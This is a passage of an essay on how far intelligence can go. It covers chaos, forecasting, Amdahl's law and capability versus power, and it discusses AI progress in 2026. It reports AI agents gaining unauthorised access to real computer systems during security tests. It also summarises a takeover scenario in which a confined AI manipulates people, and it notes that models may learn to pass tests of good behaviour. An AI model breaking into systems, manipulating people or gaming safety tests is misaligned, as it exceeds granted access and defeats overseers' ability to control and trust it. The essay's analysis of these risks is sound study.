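where the tolerance is the largest error the user can accept. Measurements that are a thousand times finer add only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, so the improvement adds ten days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten.

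Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimeters and at least L = 5 centimeters from the others. If the ball is slightly off course, it hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different point and leaves at a different angle. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R = 5. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom has then become about 2.4 centimeters, enough for the ball to miss a disk.

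Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces. He treats the width of an atom as the finest possible precision and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how exactly anything can have both a position and a speed. But the limit is much finer for heavy objects than for light ones. For an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, a rough calculation puts it near 10⁻¹⁷ meters, ten million times finer than an atom. This hardly helps the forecaster:

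| Initial error | Bounces until the error is about 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 2 |
| the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22 |

The exact number of bounces is doubtful, but the argument still holds. In practice, heat and tiny flaws in the disks would spoil the forecast much sooner. Even perfect measurements wouldn't always be enough, because an idealized pinball machine can be designed to work as a computer, and predicting its behavior can then require solving the halting problem (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

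### Forecasting the weather with hindsight

The usual view of weather forecasting, which goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, implies a stricter limit than the formula does. On this view, errors grow fastest at small scales, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first improvement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, together they could never add more than eight. Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks.

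Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran the model from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, changed the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

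The new starting conditions reduced the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and every one of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days on average and showed detectable skill up to day 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the method uses the weather that followed to work out the starting conditions. The changes to those conditions were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the state of the atmosphere, so the new conditions may well have been closer to the truth. But they also made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put them into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

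The study makes it more plausible that large-scale weather is predictable for longer than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim leave open how to find the right starting conditions in advance. Their forecasts were also still chaotic. When they ran GraphCast from two almost identical starting points, the difference between the runs doubled about once a day.

### Controlling what one cannot predict

In Heninger's account of professional pinball, good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the parts of the board where the ball moves chaotically, so they don't need to predict what it would do there. This suggests that people can plan to do reliably well at something they can't predict, although Heninger argues that nobody can.

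Another option is to keep correcting the system, for example by letting a player nudge the ball after every bounce. An error of 4 millimeters grows to 2 centimeters by the next disk, so a player who brings the ball back to within 4 millimeters of its course each time can keep it on course indefinitely. Without corrections, even a ball that starts with atomic precision stays on course for only 12 bounces. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the real example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. It can swing chaotically, but a fast vibration is enough to hold it predictably upright.

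Agents can also hedge. A couple planning an outdoor wedding can't know the weather a year ahead, but they can rent a tent. Millner and Heyen (2021) point out in *Prediction* that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones if people can adjust as they go. A farmer who can bring in the hay at two days' notice has little use for a forecast of the weather in six weeks. Someone who has to decide today where to plant an orchard can't easily adjust later.

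These replies fail when an agent acts once and then loses contact. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a long chain of events that ends with factories the AI can use to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because the chain would at some point pass through something chaotic and the AI could not correct it. An AI that stayed in touch with people and changed its plan as events unfolded would not face this obstacle.

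The same distinction applies to manipulating people. AI Impacts argues that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI then couldn't find the perfect argument by testing thousands on a simulated person. It is unknown how much of human behavior depends on such chaos. But a salesperson can persuade customers without simulating them, by watching how they react and changing her pitch.

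### Light, energy and missing evidence

Control takes time because information has to travel. No signal can travel faster than light, which takes about 19 milliseconds to get from London to New York and between 3 and 22 minutes to get from Earth to Mars. If a rock starts to slide toward a robot on Mars, a controller on Earth needs at least six minutes to see it and respond, however intelligent the controller is. Putting some of the intelligence in the robot avoids this delay, but that part then has to act without consulting the rest.

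On Earth, the speed of light leaves a lot of room for an intelligence to surpass people. Signals in human nerves travel at about 100 meters per second at most, and light is three million times faster.

Computation also needs energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's AI chips use roughly a hundred million times as much for one arithmetic operation, though each operation handles many bits. The brain also seems to be far from the limit. AI Impacts reports that applying the principle to the brain's energy use gives a limit of 10²² to 10²³ operations per second, whereas estimates based on its synapses and their firing rates range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷.

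For the hash, however, even this tiny amount of energy adds up to too much. If each of the 10⁷⁷ tries erased a single bit, the search would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, almost three trillion times as much as the Sun gives off in its entire life. A billion machines could search a billion times as fast as one, but they wouldn't reduce the energy per try. A colder computer would need less. One that never erased anything could in principle avoid the minimum altogether, but existing computers erase bits all the time.

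Lack of evidence can limit an intelligence even when energy doesn't. Suppose exactly one of a million chemical compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a laboratory can test any mixture of them. Testing one compound at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. A better chemist tests a mixture of half the compounds, then keeps dividing whichever half contains the right one. This leaves about a thousand candidates after ten tests and identifies the compound within 20, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. No one can guarantee finding it in fewer, because no test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates.

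Intelligence thus makes an enormous difference until the number of tests is down to 20, and none after that. Extra resources can still save time. If each test takes a month, a laboratory with enough equipment can number the compounds in binary and run all 20 tests at once. Test 1 contains every compound whose first digit is 1, test 2 every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Together, the results give the right compound's number.

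For some questions, no test is available. If nobody recorded a conversation and everyone who heard it is dead, the surviving evidence may fit many versions of it equally well. Better reasoning can't choose between possibilities that predict exactly the same data, as in the fourth case of the smoke alarm.

### How much room there is above people

AI Impacts uses three games to show that how much a superintelligence could outperform people depends on the task. Most people learn as children how to never lose at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better. Computers have been better than the best humans at chess since 1997. In pinball, no player, human or machine, can plan beyond the first few chaotic bounces, so a machine would have to win by reacting faster or keeping the ball away from the chaotic areas. People can therefore be close to the best possible performance either because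 a task is easy or because it is impossible to do well.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think that many important tasks are of the last kind. According to AI Impacts, they hold that detailed prediction works only over short periods and that long-term goals depend on rules of thumb that need less intelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a human executive with AI advisers could compete with an AI that ran a company by itself.

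AI Impacts finds this conclusion unlikely. Good rules of thumb for a chaotic world are hard to discover, so long-term work may still require a lot of skill even if each gain in intelligence helps less. The Swedish data might only mean that chief executives need charisma as well as intelligence, and that few people have a lot of both. The data also compare people with one another, so they provide little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

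*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that such arguments prove too much, because if chaos made long-term planning useless, humans couldn't have achieved much either. Anyone claiming that humans are near the limit of what intelligence can achieve would have to show that they have already found nearly all the usable regularities in the world, yet can still make the progress everyone expects of them. The essay argues that there is no good reason to assume so little is left. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't establish how much is left to find.

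A low ceiling can also leave room for decisive advantages. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. Based on their ratings, Komodo would win about 94 percent of single games and, if there were no draws, about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. A competitor that is far from perfect but somewhat better than people can therefore beat them almost every time if it plays enough games.

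People may also misjudge what the laws of physics allow. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* accepts that no mind can override those laws but argues that even humans can do things that look like magic to other humans. For example, Trevor Rainbolt plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken. In a video of his best moments, he identifies Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky, and he can name a country after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second. Most people would have said the picture of the sky didn't contain enough information.

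Commenters on the essay raise fair objections. The video leaves out Rainbolt's failures, and a player who makes thousands of guesses will get some astonishing ones right. He attributes his skill largely to practice, so it may be weak evidence about general intelligence. According to one commenter, programs trained for the game have been far better than him for years, which suggests that he isn't near the limit of what is possible. Another doubts that a few such abilities would be of much use, since someone who secretly had a chess champion's skill could win tournaments but would not become a ruler.

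## How much practical power broad competence brings

A chess champion's skill wins tournaments because a tournament requires little besides good moves. Ruling a country requires allies, money and usually an army as well as skill. Extra intelligence may therefore help a great deal with one goal and hardly at all with another, and people who agree about what AI systems can do still disagree sharply about how much power those abilities will bring.

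### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrowed an idea from economics in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask about the marginal returns to labor, meaning how much more a business would produce with one more worker. An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing from hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, and looking for whatever runs short once there is plenty of it. He lists five candidates:

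- the speed of the physical world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- data, which particle physicists lack although they have plenty of theories
- complexity, as in chaotic systems that nobody can predict for long
- constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

He expects some of these limits to loosen with time. For example, an intelligent system could develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. He forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be astonishing but not immediate.

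A formula known as Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, shows why the other inputs matter so much. Suppose thinking takes up a share s of the time a project needs, and waiting for the world takes up the rest. If thinking becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

For a project that used to take ten years, the new durations are:

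| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13 months | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.05 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 9.1 years | 9.01 years | 9 years |

In the last row, going from 10 times to 10,000 times saves only about five weeks.

But better thinking can also reduce the waiting, an effect the formula leaves out. The better chemist in the previous section needed 20 tests where a dull one needed half a million. Amodei's critics emphasize this effect. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubts that anyone can confidently rule out speeding up or getting around most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes. Another expects that nanotechnology could speed up experiments or, failing that, that human-like robots could make them at least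 ten times faster.

They have a point, since the share s can change. But a robot that handles test tubes faster does not make the cells in them divide faster. Someone would also have to develop the nanotechnology first, presumably with ordinary slow experiments.

### Whether institutions can hold power back

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. Their main evidence is that people today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

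Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system's power depends largely on the tools and access people give it, so institutions can limit its power without limiting its capability. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their expectation that control will stay mainly with people and organizations, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of human work. *AI as Normal Technology* lists methods of control that include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor also said that even capable systems can wield power in the world only after people and institutions make choices that allow it.

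They also expect capability to spread into ordinary work slowly, partly because test results are a poor guide to how well AI can do a job. Narayanan wrote "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day" on a slide about a study in which AI passed the bar exam.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks are weak, that there is a gap between capability and reliability, and that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields. It objects only to calling a technology "normal" when it might change human life more than any before it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that needs brains. If AI also takes over most decisions, including most of those that a chief executive like Tim Cook makes, it is unclear what work would be left for people.

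Capability seems distinct from power, much as a traveler's good judgment is distinct from the trains available at her station. People can therefore withhold power from a capable system, but they may not want to. A company whose rivals let AI agents spend money and sign contracts has a strong reason to do the same, so an agent may gain these powers without having to overcome any resistance.

### Whether a small lead is enough

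Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect much more from intelligence. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, they argue that an AI strongly superior to humans in only one or two respects might already have a decisive advantage. Small advantages can also compound. If one side's resources grow 5 percent faster than the other's every month, its relative lead doubles in about 14 months.

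A machine mind could think much faster than a human brain. The fastest nerve cells fire about a hundred times per second, while transistors can switch at least a billion times per second. Yudkowsky and Soares assume, generously to the brain, that it takes 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one nerve signal. That leaves a million signals per second, which is 10,000 times as fast as a nerve cell. A mind running at this speed would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

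Amdahl's law limits the benefit of this speed. The fast mind would spend nearly all its time waiting unless it could find goals that need little from the outside world or ways to make the outside world respond sooner.

Their historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other people without having different brains. The conquest of Mexico is mixed evidence for their view. Hernán Cortés had only hundreds of Spaniards, but tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought on his side, and smallpox had killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before he besieged it. He won some of those allies through skillful diplomacy, so strategy did bring him resources he lacked. But he was lucky to land where so many people already wanted to fight the Aztecs, and he did not plan the smallpox.

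Under all three positions, intelligence needs other inputs. They differ on how easily more intelligence can replace a missing input, and the answer probably varies by field.

### Mathematics, where thought is nearly the only input

Prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how wrong this estimate can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Mathematicians widely considered it the most important open problem in their field.

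On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had solved a famous math problem. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code humans have written. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

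According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the work, which began in an easier setting and then moved to another that offered a chance of combining two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Mathematics may suit a powerful mind better than any other field, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or license. Lean, a program that checks proofs, catches mistakes almost immediately, so a failed attempt uses up only computation. Thinking probably takes up a larger share of the time in mathematics than in any other kind of work, possibly as much as 99 percent.

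Even in mathematics, when proofs are plentiful and people have to check them by reading, the readers' time is scarce. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Lean spares people most of the work of checking a proof, but it doesn't explain the proof to them. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". So people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not really why. More intelligence might well fix this by finding a shorter proof, if there is one.

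Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) mentions people who wonder whether the proof is the beginning of superintelligence. It is very strong evidence that AI can now outdo generations of experts at a task made almost entirely of thought. It is much weaker evidence about practical power, because it comes from the field where the other inputs matter least. Many theorems already started from the assumption that the hypothesis was true, and these are now certain. That matters to mathematicians, but it gives nobody an army. (Mathematics that breaks a widely used code would be another matter.)

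### Research on AI itself

AI research needs thought too, but it also needs experiments, and these run on expensive computers. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, the company measured how often its agents finished the research tasks that staff delegated to them without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
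| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied even more with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

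Results from outside the company are just as uneven. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects the length of task that AI can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

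According to the same page, success at eight-hour tasks would not let AI take over every job that has an eight-hour day. METR's tasks are less messy than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human comparison is a skilled newcomer, not someone who has worked on the project for years. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch.

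Context, meaning what experienced colleagues know but nobody has written down, is therefore one scarce input. People can supply it, and a smarter agent can work some of it out or know what to ask. Another scarce input is judgment about which ideas are worth trying. OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Judgment is part of intelligence, so more intelligent agents should eventually be able to supply it themselves.

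Computing power is harder to replace with skill. A better researcher wastes fewer experiments, but someone still has to train a large model to find out whether the idea works.

It is hard to tell how much this help speeds up AI research overall. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

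METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

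According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The gains were also on clearly defined tasks, and The Rundown AI warns that they may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. But AI could help a great deal without visibly speeding up progress, if new ideas are getting harder to find and its help only keeps progress steady.

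By Amdahl's law, how much further the pace of AI research can rise depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking made up half of it, infinitely fast thinking could only double the pace, and METR's estimate would already be close to that limit. A tenfold speed-up would require thinking to make up at least 90 percent of the work, or AI to reduce the amount of experimenting as well. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how close the pace is to its limit.

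### A drug that still has to work in patients

The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Like any other new drug, it has to succeed in trials with patients before regulators can approve it.

The scarce input here is time in human bodies. Scarred lungs get worse over months, so a trial has to follow patients for at least that long to see whether a drug slows the damage. Trials also need enough patients to distinguish the drug's effect from ordinary variation between people. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each of two groups is

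n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the typical spread between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group. If d is 0.4, about 100 are enough, and if it is 0.8, about 25.

More intelligence could reduce the number of patients a clinical trial needs by finding a drug that works better, as Amodei argues in his essay. He thinks trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and he points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. A larger effect also tends to appear sooner.

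Even a brilliant drug designer needs large trials to find out whether a drug damages the liver of one patient in a thousand, because a trial with 25 patients will probably not include that person. An accurate simulation of the human body would help, but researchers would have to test it against real patients before anyone could trust it. Medicine therefore fits Amodei's view fairly well. AI can shorten the search for a drug far more than it can shorten the trial, so the trial takes up most of the time that remains.

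### Driverless cars and permission to drive

Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the company has found in its own analyses that the cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A good safety record doesn't guarantee driverless cars access to the roads. If one car drove past the barriers around a freeway accident, the state could bar the whole fleet from freeways.

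The cars in this example lacked competence in an unusual situation, since almost any human driver knows to stop at such barriers. More intelligence would clearly help with that. After the ban, they also lacked permission to use the freeway, which better driving helps with only indirectly. Even a car with perfect judgment would have to stay off the freeway until officials had seen enough evidence to change their minds.

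Of the four fields, driving fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view best. An institution can limit what a capable system does, even if the system is safer on average than the people it replaces. But driving may be unusually easy to regulate. A driverless car needs a license and uses public roads, where police can easily see it. An agent that writes software inside a company needs only the company's permission, which the company may be eager to give. The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

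### Forecasts that expected too little

The evidence so far suggests that intelligence meets real limits outside mathematics, but some people who follow AI closely have recently underestimated it. METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and its report surprised many readers. Anthropic had come closer about six weeks earlier, when it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the AI companies had already been warning that progress was very fast.

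At least one institution, OpenAI, has also been quick to put AI to work. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

This suggests that institutions don't always adopt new technology slowly. But OpenAI develops and sells these agents, so it has more reason to use them than a hospital or a court does. For now, any power the agents bring belongs to the company rather than to its models.

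The forecasts that proved too low were about the speed of progress, so their errors do not rule out a limit. It would still be unwise to rely on a limit merely because progress has not reached it yet.

### Access that nobody granted

In 2026, several AI agents got into computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during tests of the models' security skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

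Other developers had incidents too. On September 30, METR's president discussed patterns across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

These incidents are evidence against a strict separation of capability from power. People who expect general intelligence to bring power assume that an agent can get the resources its plans need, and in these cases, sufficiently skilled agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. "Least privilege" works only if the agent can't extend its own privileges. An agent skilled at breaking into computers can gain access without any institution choosing to allow it.

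The incidents don't show that this works in general. The agents were already strong in exactly the skill they needed, and someone else's mistake gave them the opportunity. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is limited reassurance, since most of those runs probably offered neither a reason nor a chance to break in, but it is consistent with the idea that such power depends on particular opportunities. Access to a computer also doesn't give an agent control over things a computer can't control, such as a patient's lungs or a regulator's trust.

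### How much ability serious harm requires

Serious harm requires much less than omnipotence. In the notation of the opening section, let H be the class of seriously harmful outcomes and r₀ the resources an agent actually has. The agent is able to cause serious harm if

∃t ∈ H: S(a, t, r₀)

provided that nobody stops it. One task is enough. People with ordinary abilities have emptied banks and started wars, and none of them could have predicted the weather a year ahead or inverted a secure hash. An argument that AI can never be all-powerful therefore does almost nothing to show that it is safe.

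Generality also doesn't show that a system is dangerous. An agent can succeed at every task up to some level of difficulty while every task in H lies above that level, like the apprentice locksmith who can open only the easiest locks. It may also lack the resources those tasks require, or face opponents who have more. And a system can be dangerous without being general. A program that only finds flaws in hospital software could do great damage if attackers used it.

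The level of ability that worries Amodei is high but far below omnipotence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that his concern for civilization begins with what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. This is a useful description of ability, but the threshold for harm also depends on what access such a system would have and how well others could defend themselves.

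In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behavior, and they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

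This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Its reasoning matters more than its verdict. If a system is safe because it is not capable enough, that judgment has to be made again whenever the system improves, and METR's figures suggest that Anthropic's systems are improving faster than they used to. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning for AI that automates research.

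Reassessing the risk is difficult. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a more powerful AI would try to escape human control. Models that do well on tests of good behavior may only have learned to pass them. Jurkovic and her colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.
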